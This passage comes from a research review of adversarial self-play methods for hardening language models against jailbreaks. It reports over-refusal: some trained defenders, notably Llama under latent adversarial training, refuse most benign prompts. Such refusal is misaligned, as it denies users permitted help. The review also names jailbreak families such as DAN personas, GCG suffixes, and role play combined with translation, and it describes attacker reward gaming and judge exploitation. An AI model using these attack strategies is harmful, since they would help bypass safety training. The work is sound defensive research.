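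La Malfa and colleagues came closer to measuring exploitability when they tested their own attackers, trained with separate weights, against Self-RedTeam defenders of the same size. GPT-5.4 judged 100 attempts for each. The attackers succeeded 17% of the time against the 3B defender and 18% against the 7B, compared with 35% and 24% against the original models. Self-RedTeam roughly halved an unfamiliar attacker's success against the 3B model but may have made no difference for the 7B. These attackers had trained against different defenders, so the best possible attacker against Self-RedTeam would succeed at least as often.

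## Experiments with separate attackers and other game designs

Self-RedTeam uses one network as both attacker and defender, gives the attacker the opposite of the defender's reward, and has been compared only with training that has no attacker. Later systems use separate networks for the two roles and change the rewards. Two of them have also been compared with training against an attacker that rewrites prompts but does not learn. In their developers' tests, these two resist attacks considerably better than Self-RedTeam, but the attacker's learning seems to account for little of the improvement.

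### Why a zero-sum attacker can win with gibberish

Paulus and colleagues built AdvGame from two separate models. For Qwen2.5-7B, both players start as copies of that model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the attacker is the variant with its refusals removed. The seeds are plain harmful and benign requests from WildJailbreak, as in Self-RedTeam. One round of training goes like this:

1. The attacker rewrites a seed in two different ways.
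2. A judge model rejects any rewrite that changes the seed's meaning.
3. The defender answers each remaining rewrite twice.
4. The judge picks the better answer in each pair. For a benign seed, this is the more helpful one. For a harmful seed, it is the better deflection, a safe reply that offers related information.
5. The judge compares the two rewrites by the better answer to each, and picks the one that served the attacker best.
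6. Both models learn to make the winning texts more likely and the losing ones less likely.

The simplest rule for step 5 would reverse the defender's preferences, making the game zero-sum. This is a problem because a defender can fail in ways unrelated to safety. The table shows how three answers to a harmful request would fare.

| Answer | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward, zero-sum | Attacker's reward, AdvGame |
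|---|---|---|---|
| Good deflection | High | Low | Low |
| Harmful help | Low | High | High |
| Gibberish | Low | High | Low |

In the zero-sum version, an attacker that only confuses the defender scores as well as one that gets harmful help. Training therefore does little to push the attacker toward real jailbreaks, and the defender gets little training against them.

AdvGame rewards the attacker only when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a benign one, so the attacker has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other.

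Self-RedTeam is less exposed to this problem than the argument suggests. If its judge labels gibberish as harmless and not a refusal, the defender scores 0 for gibberish on a harmful prompt, compared with 2 for refusing and −2 for a harmful answer. Relative to a refusal, the attacker therefore gains 2 points from gibberish and 4 from a real jailbreak. On a benign prompt, gibberish would get the defender the maximum score. The main AdvGame ablations do not include a zero-sum version, so they do not isolate the effect of changing the rewards.

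### AdvGame against familiar and unfamiliar attacks

Paulus and colleagues tested the original models, Self-RedTeam and AdvGame under the same conditions. For Qwen they used the Self-RedTeam weights that Liu and colleagues had released, and for Llama they trained their own version with the public code. These are the attack success rates:

| Test | Qwen, original | Qwen, Self-RedTeam | Qwen, AdvGame | Llama, original | Llama, Self-RedTeam | Llama, AdvGame |
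|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% | 58.6% | 11.5% | 6.4% |
| HarmBench, adversarial | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% | 25.0% | 14.9% | 7.4% |
| DAN | 36.3% | 36.3% | 10.3% | 49.3% | 32.3% | 42.0% |
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% | 42.5% | 23.7% | 9.1% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% | 49.0% | 34.5% | 12.8% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% | 42.8% | 25.3% | 24.4% |

GPT-4o, which was not used in training, judged the first three tests. The large drops on those tests are therefore unlikely to come from the defender learning to exploit flaws in the judge it was trained with.

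PAIR and TAP adapt to the model under test, and AdvGame did not train on either. The two attacks' success rates fell by 74% to 84%, which is strong evidence of robustness to new search methods. The prompts may be less new, because all three methods use a language model to rewrite harmful requests in readable prose.

GCG is a better test of an unfamiliar kind of attack because it produces unreadable strings, which the AdvGame attacker avoids by design. Training still cut GCG's success rate by more than half on Qwen, but a quarter of the requests succeeded, and AdvGame did no better than Self-RedTeam. DAN's persona prompts also remained effective against the Llama defender.

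AdvGame did little harm to the models' general ability. MMLU scores barely changed. On Arena-Hard, where a judge compares answers to difficult user requests, Qwen's score rose from 55.5 to 61.3 and Llama's from 33.6 to 41.0. On AlpacaEval 2, Qwen's score fell by 2.3 points and Llama's rose by 2.9.

Over-refusal was a more serious problem for Llama than for Qwen. After AdvGame, Llama's compliance with WildJailbreak's benign prompts, which look like jailbreaks but ask for nothing harmful, fell from 98.8% to 69.9%, although Paulus and colleagues describe the loss as slight. Qwen's fell only from 100% to 94.4%. Llama's compliance on XSTest, whose benign questions sound dangerous but are not disguised as jailbreaks, rose from 84.4% to 88.0%. The Llama defender seems to have started treating the jailbreak format itself as a sign of harm, much as Claude v1.3 treated role play.

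### What the learning attacker added

In one AdvGame ablation, the attacker learned to produce prompts in the right format but not to jailbreak, while the defender trained as usual. A similar experiment could have shown whether Self-RedTeam's benefit came from the game or from practice on disguised prompts. All the versions below started from Qwen2.5-7B, and the middle three columns are attack success rates.

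| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% | 55.5 |
| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 61.3 |
| Attacker does not learn to jailbreak | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% | 61.8 |
| Judge scores one answer at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% | 56.3 |
| No weight averaging | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% | 60.6 |

With the frozen attacker, attack success fell by 53 points on WildJailbreak and 21 on DAN, compared with 61 and 26 in the full game. On HarmBench the two versions were practically equal. Letting the attacker learn therefore helped, and it halved the remaining failures on WildJailbreak, but most of the protection came from training on prompts that a frozen attacker had rewritten.

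The other two changes mattered more. When the judge scored answers separately instead of comparing them, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded more than three times as often. This supports Paulus and colleagues' view that separate scores are easier to exploit.

Weight averaging had the largest effect. During training, AdvGame generates prompts and answers with a moving average of each model's recent weights rather than the newest weights, and the averaged defender is also the final model. The decay rate is 0.95, which normally means that each step keeps 95% of the old average, so the average reflects roughly the last 20 steps. Paulus and colleagues suggest that without averaging, the models overfit to recent changes.

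This fits the earlier finding that players in a zero-sum game can keep cycling while their average strategies approach an equilibrium. *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games* (2024) applies that idea to an attacker and a defender. In each round of its theoretical algorithm, each player improves against the other's last strategy, with a KL penalty for moving away from its own. The algorithm outputs each player's average strategy over all rounds.

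The proof relies on regret, the amount by which a player would have done better on average with the best single strategy in hindsight. Let V(Aₜ, Dₜ) be the defender's score in round t, and let "avg" be the average over rounds. The two regrets are

max over D of avg V(Aₜ, D) − avg V(Aₜ, Dₜ)

for the defender, and

avg V(Aₜ, Dₜ) − min over A of avg V(A, Dₜ)

for the attacker. When we add them, the scores from actual play cancel. What remains is the best score any defender could get against the average attacker, minus the worst score any attacker could force on the average defender. This difference is zero only at an equilibrium. If both regrets shrink towards zero, the averages approach an equilibrium even when the individual rounds never settle.

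The theorem makes it less surprising that AdvGame's defender is more robust when it changes slowly and trains against a slowly changing opponent. It does not directly explain this result, because it concerns averaged strategies and AdvGame averages weights.

Another variant, AdvGame-GRPO, uses numerical scores and an algorithm like Self-RedTeam's. Paulus and colleagues consider it the variant closest to Self-RedTeam, differing mainly in its separate models and new attacker rewards. On WildJailbreak, attacks succeeded 22.3% of the time against AdvGame-GRPO and 41.1% against Self-RedTeam. The improvement was smaller on DAN (31.7% vs. 36.3%) and HarmBench (14.9% vs. 16.8%). The two systems also used different judges, so using separate models can account for only part of these gains.

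### MAGIC gives the attacker a head start

Wen and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 refused to write attacks, which made it a poor attacker to train against, so in MAGIC they taught the attacker to write them before the game began. The harmful examples came from SorryBench, which contains 440 plain requests and versions of each rewritten using 20 strategies, including role play, persuasion, encodings and translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the reasoning that might lead from each plain request to its rewritten version. The attacker also trained on 20,000 benign prompts.

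In the game itself, the two separate models take turns training, starting with the defender. Each trains for 15 steps while the other stays fixed. The game uses 30,000 seeds from WildJailbreak, half of them harmful. MAGIC has no KL penalty, so training doesn't discourage its defender from moving away from the starting model's unsafe answers.

The attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B depend heavily on who judges the answers:

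| Test | Judge | Original | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, plain requests | Qwen3Guard | 25.0% | 4.7% | 1.9% |
| HarmBench, plain requests | GPT-4o | 25.6% | 19.4% | 13.4% |
| HarmBench, adversarial | Qwen3Guard | 36.3% | 23.7% | 5.5% |
| WildJailbreak | Qwen3Guard | 70.1% | 44.2% | 19.8% |
| DAN | Qwen3Guard | 32.7% | 32.3% | 4.3% |
| PAIR | GPT-4o | 44.4% | 31.9% | 25.3% |
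| TAP | GPT-4o | 63.8% | 40.0% | 35.6% |
| AutoDAN | GPT-4o | 47.8% | 30.3% | 24.4% |
| GCG | GPT-4o | 43.9% | 22.5% | 11.3% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | GPT-4o | 75.0% | 66.9% | 54.7% |

Both sets of results for plain requests use the same 320 prompts. The two judges gave similar results for the original model, but GPT-4o flagged seven times as many failures in the MAGIC defender as Qwen3Guard did. Qwen3Guard was also the judge during MAGIC's training, so training may have removed the harmful answers it could detect and left some that it could not.

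That cannot be the whole explanation, because Self-RedTeam trained with a different guard model and its results differ by a factor of four. GPT-4o counted only answers with the highest harm score as failures, so its standard wasn't looser. But the two tests used different software, which may have handled the answers differently. Wen and colleagues consider GPT-4o the more rigorous judge, and its results are the safer guide to MAGIC's robustness. They show a real but smaller improvement over Self-RedTeam.

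MAGIC did little damage to the 7B model's other abilities. Compliance with WildJailbreak's benign prompts fell from 99.2% to 96.8%, and the AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell from 33.7% to 33.2%. The 14B model's win rate fell more, from 38.1% to 31.0%.

### Which attack patterns were really unseen

Wen and colleagues claim that training against a changing attacker helps the defender generalise to unseen attack patterns. The best evidence is the results on GCG and the two versions of AutoDAN, which MAGIC did not train on. PAIR and TAP were also absent from training, but their rewrites may resemble those of MAGIC's attacker. AutoDAN-Turbo still succeeded more than half the time against the 7B defender, although its success rate against the 14B defender fell from 79.1% to 30.3%.

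The WildJailbreak result is weaker evidence because the seeds came from the same collection. Many of DAN's persona prompts are a form of role play, which is one of the 20 strategies the attacker had learned.

The paper also presents attack strategies that the attacker seems to have invented. Its main example combines role play with translation into French. The warm-up data included both, so only the combination was new. A better test left encodings and translations out of the warm-up data and then classified the attacker's prompts throughout training. Types of attack that were rare or absent in the warm-up data became common, such as requests with many stacked conditions or a seemingly legitimate excuse.

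This shows that the attacker can go beyond its examples, but not that the defender can. Researchers could test the defender trained in this restricted game on encoded and translated requests. The main results don't include a test on a known family of attacks that was left out of training.

Wen and colleagues used X-Teaming to test the models in multi-turn conversations, with 158 harmful requests and ten attack plans for each. At least one plan succeeded for 94.9% of requests against the original 7B model, 89.9% against Self-RedTeam and 85.4% against MAGIC. The share of individual plans that succeeded fell from 50.7% to 43.0% with MAGIC and hardly changed with Self-RedTeam. MAGIC's defender failed on about 135 of the 158 requests even though conversations may not have been entirely new to it, since Wen and colleagues had extended MAGIC's game to several turns for this experiment.

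### A frozen attacker blocks more and refuses more

MAGIC's ablations again used Qwen2.5-7B. One version had no attacker, one had a frozen pre-trained attacker, and one had a learning attacker without the warm-up.

| Training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Compliance, benign WildJailbreak | Compliance, benign XSTest | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% | 33.7% |
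| No attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% | 34.5% |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% | 23.5% |
| Learning attacker, no warm-up | 8.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 28.2% |
| Full MAGIC | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% | 33.2% |

Attacks succeeded more often against full MAGIC than against the other three trained versions, but it was better at recognising harmless requests. The defender trained without an attacker refused half of the benign prompts that looked like jailbreaks, while the one trained against a frozen attacker did poorly on XSTest and lost much of its general helpfulness.

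One possible reason is that MAGIC's attacker also rewrites benign seed prompts and earns a reward when the defender refuses them. As the attacker gets better at causing these refusals, the defender has to judge the underlying request rather than its wording. A frozen attacker gives the defender less practice at this.

In AdvGame, by contrast, training against the learning attacker made attacks less successful. The main AdvGame ablation table gives no compliance rates, so it is unclear whether the frozen attacker had an advantage there too. In both systems, training against a frozen attacker gave the defender most or all of the resistance to WildJailbreak that the full game provided. The learning attacker's contribution was useful, but neither ablation tested whether it carried over to PAIR or TAP.

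### One defender in four sets of tests

AdvGame and MAGIC cannot be ranked from these papers because their tests differ. Both ran the PAIR attack on Qwen2.5-7B, for example, but MAGIC limited PAIR to three rounds with a small attacker model, while AdvGame used the HarmBench defaults.

Self-RedTeam's 7B defender provides a check on the tests themselves, because it appears in all four papers. These are its attack success rates before and after training:

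| Test | Liu and colleagues | La Malfa and colleagues | Paulus and colleagues | Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 86.4% → 48.9% | 89.7% → 72.6% | 69.6% → 41.1% | 70.1% → 44.2% |
| HarmBench, adversarial | 27.8% → 16.1% | 23.4% → 15.6% | 31.6% → 16.8% | 36.3% → 23.7% |
| DAN | 39.0% → 22.2% | 61.3% → 42.3% | 36.3% → 36.3% | 32.7% → 32.3% |

The starting rates differ too much to compare columns, but the changes within each column are informative. HarmBench attacks became a third to a half less successful in every paper. On WildJailbreak, two of the three re-tests found a relative drop close to the original one, so La Malfa and colleagues' small improvement now looks like the exception. The improvement on DAN disappeared in two of the three re-tests. It was already the least consistent of Self-RedTeam's results, and it should not count as evidence that the training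 generalises to persona prompts.

### Separate adapters on a frozen model

AdvGame and MAGIC change so many things at once that they say little about whether shared weights weaken self-play. La Malfa and colleagues designed a closer comparison. Their method, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, puts their proposed remedy into practice by training a separate LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, for each role on a frozen model. They adapted Self-RedTeam's code and kept its judge. These are attack success rates, with Self-RedTeam first and the adapters second:

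| Test | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 88.5%, 72.1% | 72.6%, 75.6% | 66.1%, 70.6% |
| HarmBench, adversarial | 15.6%, 8.8% | 15.6%, 15.6% | 5.6%, 9.3% |
| DAN | 60.3%, 32.0% | 42.3%, 38.3% | 46.7%, 44.6% |
| WildGuardTest, adversarial | 23.4%, 12.2% | 17.8%, 16.9% | 11.6%, 13.1% |

The adapters are clearly better at 3B, but the results are mixed at 7B, and Self-RedTeam does better on three of the four tests at 14B, so the abstract's claim of consistent improvements over self-play is too strong. The adapters do better on StrongREJECT at every size, with the largest gap at 7B, where they gave safe responses 64.4% of the time, compared with 37.1% for Self-RedTeam.

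Even the result at 3B might come from freezing the model rather than separating the roles. Self-RedTeam updates every weight, while the adapters add at most 3.3% to the number of parameters. Training a small model that heavily can damage it. The 3B Self-RedTeam model's average on five reasoning tests fell from 74.5% to 67.1%, compared with 73.8% for the adapters. That model also largely lost the game's reasoning format. Testing a single adapter shared by both roles would show whether separating the roles matters or whether freezing the model is enough.

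Adapters brought problems of their own. Some training runs collapsed into nonsense, such as endless exclamation marks, and the larger models needed careful tuning.

### Cross-play between rival teams

Cross-play pairs each attacker with a defender from another training run. In the test described earlier, La Malfa and colleagues ran attackers from this adapter training against Self-RedTeam's defenders. They also ran Self-RedTeam's attackers against the adapter defenders, again using 100 harmful requests. In the table, each attacker's rival is the defender from the other method.

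| Attacker | Original 3B | Rival 3B defender | Original 7B | Rival 7B defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate adapters | 35% | 17% | 24% | 18% |
| Self-RedTeam | 18% | 6% | 9% | 6% |

La Malfa and colleagues conclude that the Self-RedTeam defender is markedly more permissive. But the adapter attackers were about twice as successful as the Self-RedTeam attackers against the original models, which had trained against neither. Compared with the original models, the adapter defender reduced successful attacks by 67% at 3B, and the Self-RedTeam defender by 51%. At 7B the reductions were 33% and 25%, and the 33% figure rests on a difference of three requests. The experiment is good evidence that separate adapters produce a stronger attacker, but weak evidence that they produce a stronger defender.

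The stronger attackers wrote longer prompts. At 7B, their attacks averaged 251 tokens, compared with 90 for Self-RedTeam, and placed the request in a more elaborate setting. At 3B, some attacks also contained leftover instructions about how to revise a prompt.

These results fit the view that sharing weights limits the attacker. For the defender, however, Wang and colleagues found that Safety Self-Play became less robust when they used separate models. Together with the mixed benchmark results at 7B and 14B, this suggests that separating the roles is not a reliable way to improve the defender.

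### Training against a population

Developers can also save whole models and train against a mixture of them, instead of averaging past strategies or keeping only the latest opponent. In the earlier game with two attacks, suppose the attacker starts with only attack A and the defender with only defence 1. The attacker adds B, its best response to defence 1, and the defender then adds defence 2, its best response to B. Solving the game with all four options gives the equilibrium found earlier. None of these options improves on it for either player, so the process stops, even if there is an attack C that the search missed.

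Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, applied this procedure to language models with 3 billion parameters. In each iteration, they trained a new attacker and a new defender against mixtures of the other side's saved models. They then played all the saved models against each other and computed an approximate equilibrium from the resulting table of scores. Attackers received a bonus for being different from one another. Each conversation had three rounds and began with a prompt from a dataset written by people.

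Their measure of exploitability adds up what both players could gain by switching to a best response, so in a zero-sum game it is an upper bound on the defender's own exploitability. The measure fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 on their toxicity scale over 15 iterations. Against the final defenders, the human-written prompts succeeded 1% of the time, down from 52%, and attacks in the later rounds succeeded about 10% of the time.

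A comparison with ordinary training is more relevant to unfamiliar attackers. On the same scale, positive scores mean harmful answers. A defender trained against one fixed attacker scored −9.65 against that attacker but +7.43 against the population's attackers, so it was unsafe against opponents it hadn't trained with. The population's defenders scored −6.90 against an attacker trained outside the population, which had scored +10.02 against the original model.

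This directly demonstrates that training against one fixed attacker can fail to generalise, and that a population can help. It is limited evidence about current models because the models tested are small and date from 2023, and the toxicity model that scored these contests also supplied the training rewards. A developer who wants the equilibrium's protection would also have to run the whole mixture of defenders.

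A version that needs less compute keeps old attackers but trains only one defender. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (2025) trains a tool-using agent against every earlier checkpoint of the attacker so that it still resists old attacks. In the test environments BrowserGym and AgentDojo, attacks succeeded significantly less often than against the original model, and the agents completed more of their tasks. A comparison with only the original model cannot show how much of the improvement comes from the population of attackers and how much from the rest of the training. *CoER* (2026), a defence against indirect prompt injection, also uses a population of past models.

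### A game between helpfulness and harmlessness

Some defences that invoke a Nash equilibrium have no attacker in the game. *AGD* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) sets up a game between two small networks inside the defended model. The networks adjust the activity of selected attention heads, the components that control which earlier words the model draws on. One network pushes towards helpful answers and the other towards harmless ones, until they reach an equilibrium or a limit on the number of rounds. A second model, fine-tuned for safety, then influences the choice of each word.

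Pan and colleagues present the method as a defence against out-of-distribution attacks. They tested GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and DeepInception on three older 7B models, with 50 prompts for each attack. None of the attacks worked on Vicuna, and the highest success rate on any model was 8%. With 50 prompts, zero successes is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%.

The ablations show that this protection came mainly from the safety-tuned model rather than the internal game. Replacing the game with a single adjustment raised average attack success from 0% to 1.5% on Vicuna and from 2.5% to 13.5% on Guanaco, while removing the safety-tuned model raised it to about 75% on both. The equilibrium also does not affect which attacks the defence can stop, because neither player searches for attacks.

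### Who measured the distance from equilibrium

Only Ma and colleagues tracked exploitability during training, and their estimate covers only the opponents their search could find. *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games* derives a formula for the distance from equilibrium. Paulus and colleagues prove that AdvGame has a unique equilibrium, but their main results do not measure how close the trained models came to it. Given ten tries at each HarmBench request, AdvGame's attacker broke through the matching Qwen defender on 11.3% of the requests.

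Wen and colleagues infer an equilibrium because results gradually stop changing in a grid of matches between attackers and defenders saved at different stages of training. Another of their experiments casts doubt on this inference. They gave 600 harmful requests to MAGIC's trained attacker and to an ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, and each model rewrote every request once. Against the original Qwen model, the trained attacker succeeded 58.0% of the time and the untrained one 37.3%. Against the MAGIC defender, the rates were 9.0% and 10.5%. The difference between the last two rates could be chance, but an attacker at equilibrium should do at least as well as any alternative, and the trained attacker had no detectable advantage over the untrained one against this defender. The results may have stopped changing because the attacker stopped finding new attacks while the defender still had weaknesses.

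## Comparisons with safety training that uses no game

Training against an opponent might make a model more robust to unfamiliar prompts, but so might any training on hard and varied examples. In AdvGame and MAGIC, training against a frozen attacker provided most or all of the protection on WildJailbreak, which favours the explanation that hard and varied examples are enough. Other methods use no attacker model. If they protect a model as well as self-play does, developers have little reason to use self-play.

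### How each rival should generalise

Latent adversarial training disturbs the model's internal activations, the numbers a network computes on its way from prompt to answer. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) splits the model into a part f, which turns a prompt x into activations, and a part g, which turns activations into an answer. At each step, a search finds a small disturbance δ that pushes the model towards a harmful answer. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model gives a harmless answer y anyway. In simplified form, it minimises the loss

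L(g(f(x) + δ), y), where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The limit ε keeps the disturbance small. This is still a contest between two sides, but one side is calculated anew for each example and does not learn from earlier steps.

If the model is safe against every disturbance within the limit, it will also be safe on any new prompt whose activations lie within ε of f(x), however different the wording. That could include disguises nobody has thought of yet. The same reasoning predicts over-refusal, because the model will also refuse a harmless prompt whose activations lie that close to a harmful one's.

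Circuit breakers disrupt the internal representations that accompany harmful content, and Hu and colleagues describe them as remapping these representations to refusal states. Because the method targets harmful content rather than the prompt, it should work regardless of the attack.

Hu and colleagues' method, distributional adversarial training, adds the varied prompts from their diffusion model to continuous adversarial training, which alters the numerical representation of a prompt's words. The added prompts should cover more of the language people use, and the alterations should cover small variations on each prompt.

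Reasoning-based training relies on written rules. One version, deliberative alignment, teaches a model to reason explicitly about a safety specification before it answers (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *The Alignment Waltz*). A rule against helping with fraud can apply to insurance fraud even if no training example mentions insurance. The model still has to recognise that a disguised request falls under the rule, so a new attack method could defeat it even when a new harm topic would not.

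### Self-RedTeam against two rivals

Liu and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam with latent adversarial training and circuit breakers on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The first three columns of results show attack success rates, and the next two show how often the model complied with benign prompts.

| Model and training | WildJailbreak | HarmBench, adversarial | DAN | Benign WildJailbreak | Benign XSTest | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
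|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 67.5% | 25.9% | 54.0% | 98.4% | 92.4% | 24.7% |
| Llama, Self-RedTeam | 19.2% | 13.8% | 21.3% | 90.8% | 94.8% | 22.0% |
| Llama, latent adversarial | 13.8% | 2.3% | 1.0% | 82.4% | 0.4% | 9.7% |
| Llama, circuit breakers | 31.2% | 10.5% | 5.0% | 89.2% | 93.6% | 25.7% |
| Qwen, original | 86.4% | 27.8% | 39.0% | 99.2% | 94.8% | 35.0% |
| Qwen, Self-RedTeam | 48.4% | 16.5% | 21.7% | 97.6% | 96.4% | 35.8% |
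| Qwen, latent adversarial | 22.8% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 88.4% | 55.2% | 32.2% |
| Qwen, circuit breakers | 86.5% | 28.9% | 36.3% | 99.6% | 95.2% | 35.5% |

Latent adversarial training nearly eliminated harmful answers on HarmBench and DAN, but it made Llama impractical for ordinary use. On XSTest, the trained model gave safe responses to 99.5% of harmful questions but complied with only 0.4% of benign ones, so it barely distinguished between them.

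Blanket refusal doesn't explain all of the model's results, because on WildJailbreak it complied with 82.4% of benign prompts and gave harmful answers to only 13.8% of harmful ones. The extreme over-refusal may also depend on the settings. Hu and colleagues tested a version of the older Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training, and it complied with 44.4% of XSTest's benign questions, compared with 66.0% for the original.

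Circuit breakers, which use no attacker, are a more serious challenge to the case for self-play. On Llama, they beat Self-RedTeam on DAN and HarmBench, the two tests further from Self-RedTeam's training data, with similar compliance on benign prompts and a higher AlpacaEval win rate. Self-RedTeam did better on WildJailbreak, which supplied its seed prompts.

On Qwen, circuit breakers had almost no effect. Attack success on WildGuardTest's adversarial prompts fell from 30.3% to 29.7%, and no result in the table changed by more than three points. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the method's sensitivity to model architecture and to details such as which layers it targets. Self-RedTeam used the same main settings on Qwen as on Llama, which is a practical advantage. However, the circuit breaker may have had so little effect because it needed different settings, so the Qwen result is weak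 evidence of how well the method generalises when it works.

The comparison uses the same starting models and tests, but not the same training data or compute. WildGuard, the judge in Self-RedTeam's training, also helped score the tests, which could favour Self-RedTeam. The results therefore cannot isolate the effect of the game, but they do show that Llama, at least, can become much more resistant to persona prompts without a game.

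### Wider coverage of harmful prompts

Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, and kept the 16 per behaviour that worked best against the model before training. They then tested the trained models on 100 requests from another collection, JailbreakBench. The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3 8B. The last column counts a request as a failure if any attack succeeded, including repeated attempts with the plain request.

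| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Continuous adversarial | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Latent adversarial | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 92% | 94% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| Distributional adversarial | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

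MixAT combines continuous perturbations with GCG attacks during training. It is the strongest of the other methods in the table's last column, with a failure rate of 77% compared with 36% for distributional training. Nearly all of that difference comes from the Inpainting attack, which uses the same diffusion method that generated the prompts for distributional training. On the other attacks in the table, distributional training does about as well as MixAT or slightly worse.

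Inpainting, which was unfamiliar to the other trained defenders, succeeded against them between 77% and 94% of the time, even though they had become much harder to break with GCG and PAIR. Training without a game can therefore also leave a very large generalisation gap. The comparison did not include self-play, so it leaves open whether self-play would have done any better.

The defender that trained on the diffusion prompts without disturbances did well against Inpainting but badly against Best-of-N. When the disturbances were added, it did well against Best-of-N. The diffusion prompts and the disturbances each seem to protect against a different kind of unfamiliar prompt, and training on a wider range of prompts did little to protect against attacks outside that range. The main results don't include tests on prompts in the past tense or in other languages, the two weaknesses that Hu and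 colleagues used to motivate the method.

Variety did help within that range. In a separate experiment, raising the number of diffusion prompts per behaviour from one to 16 cut Inpainting's success rate from 54% to 22%. At equal compliance, training on the 16 most effective prompts gave that 22% rate, while training on the 16 least effective gave 61%, which was worse than the 54% from a single effective prompt per behaviour. An attacker in a game also finds prompts that the current defender handles badly, but here a one-off search against the original model was enough to find useful ones.

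Hu and colleagues used the same number of weight updates and the same optimiser settings across methods. They tuned those settings on continuous adversarial training, so the tuning did not favour their own method. They did not count the compute used to generate and score about 100,000 candidate prompts. The StrongREJECT judge that selected the training prompts also scored the tests. Distributional training lowered compliance with XSTest's benign questions from 66.0% to 46.4% on Llama, the same level as continuous adversarial training, and from 74.8% to 46.4% on Qwen2.5-14B.

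### Two agents that cooperate

Zhang and colleagues' method, WaltzRL, also uses a second player, but as a partner rather than an opponent. A conversation agent answers the user, and a feedback agent checks the answer for harm and needless refusal. If the feedback agent finds a problem, it explains what to change, and the conversation agent revises its answer. Developers release both agents together, whereas Self-RedTeam's attacker has no role after training.

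The conversation agent and the feedback agent both gain from better answers. The conversation agent earns 1 for an answer that is safe and doesn't refuse a harmless request, and 0 otherwise. The feedback agent's reward is mainly the change in that score. It gains 1 if its advice turns a bad answer into a good one and loses 1 if its advice makes a good answer bad, provided it had labelled the first answer correctly.

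Both agents start as Llama 3.1 8B, and the training prompts come from WildJailbreak and OR-Bench. FORTRESS is a separate collection of harmful and benign prompts, so it is the better test of robustness to unfamiliar ones. The first two columns are attack success rates and the last two are over-refusal rates.

| System | WildJailbreak | FORTRESS, harmful | OR-Bench | FORTRESS, benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
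| Original model | 39.0% | 40.4% | 45.3% | 6.0% |
| One model, same reward | 13.2% | 22.8% | 11.9% | 5.2% |
| Original with Llama Guard 4 | 16.0% | 11.0% | 48.7% | 11.0% |
| Frozen conversation agent, trained feedback agent | 8.1% | 6.6% | 22.4% | 6.0% |
| WaltzRL | 4.6% | 6.2% | 9.9% | 5.4% |

The two harmful sets were about equally hard for the original model. Reinforcement learning on a single model reduced attack success by 66% on WildJailbreak but only 44% on FORTRESS, leaving a gap of almost ten points between the two success rates. With WaltzRL, the gap was 1.6 points.

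WaltzRL's robustness to unfamiliar prompts seems to come from having a second model check the answers, and much less from the two models adapting to each other. The version that froze the conversation agent, the model that answers users, did almost as well as WaltzRL on both parts of FORTRESS. Training the agents together mainly improved results on WildJailbreak and OR-Bench, the collections used in training. Llama Guard 4, an ordinary safety classifier, also helped more on FORTRESS than reinforcement learning did, but it led to more refusals.

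One further test modestly supports reasoning-based training. Zhang and colleagues gave the original conversation agent the correct verdict on its first answer, in a standard sentence with no explanation. Attacks from FORTRESS then succeeded 10.4% of the time, and over-refusal on OR-Bench was 28.2%. Both rates were lower when the trained feedback agent worked with the same frozen model, even though that agent had to reach its own verdict. Explaining what is wrong with an answer seems to help a model more than giving it only the verdict.

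WaltzRL and the single-model baseline share a starting model and a reward, but WaltzRL trains a second 8-billion-parameter model and runs it after release. This feedback agent reads every first answer, although its feedback triggered a revision for only 6.7% of ordinary AlpacaEval prompts. The safety tests use fixed prompts, so they don't include an attacker that adapts to both agents. Zhang and colleagues did not test Self-RedTeam, and the published rates for the two methods can't be compared reliably because the test procedures differ.

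### What automated researchers found

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods. The agents proposed methods, tried them on small open models and built on one another's results. Each method got about 30 minutes on one GPU. The agents could not use test data or copy answers from a stronger model.

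The agents tried to improve Phi-4-mini's scores against three kinds of jailbreak: suffixes, personas and rewrites. Chen and colleagues then tested the best method on StrongREJECT, with a family of jailbreaks that the agents had not seen. For prompt injection, they used InjecAgent as the held-out test, which adds tools to the setting.

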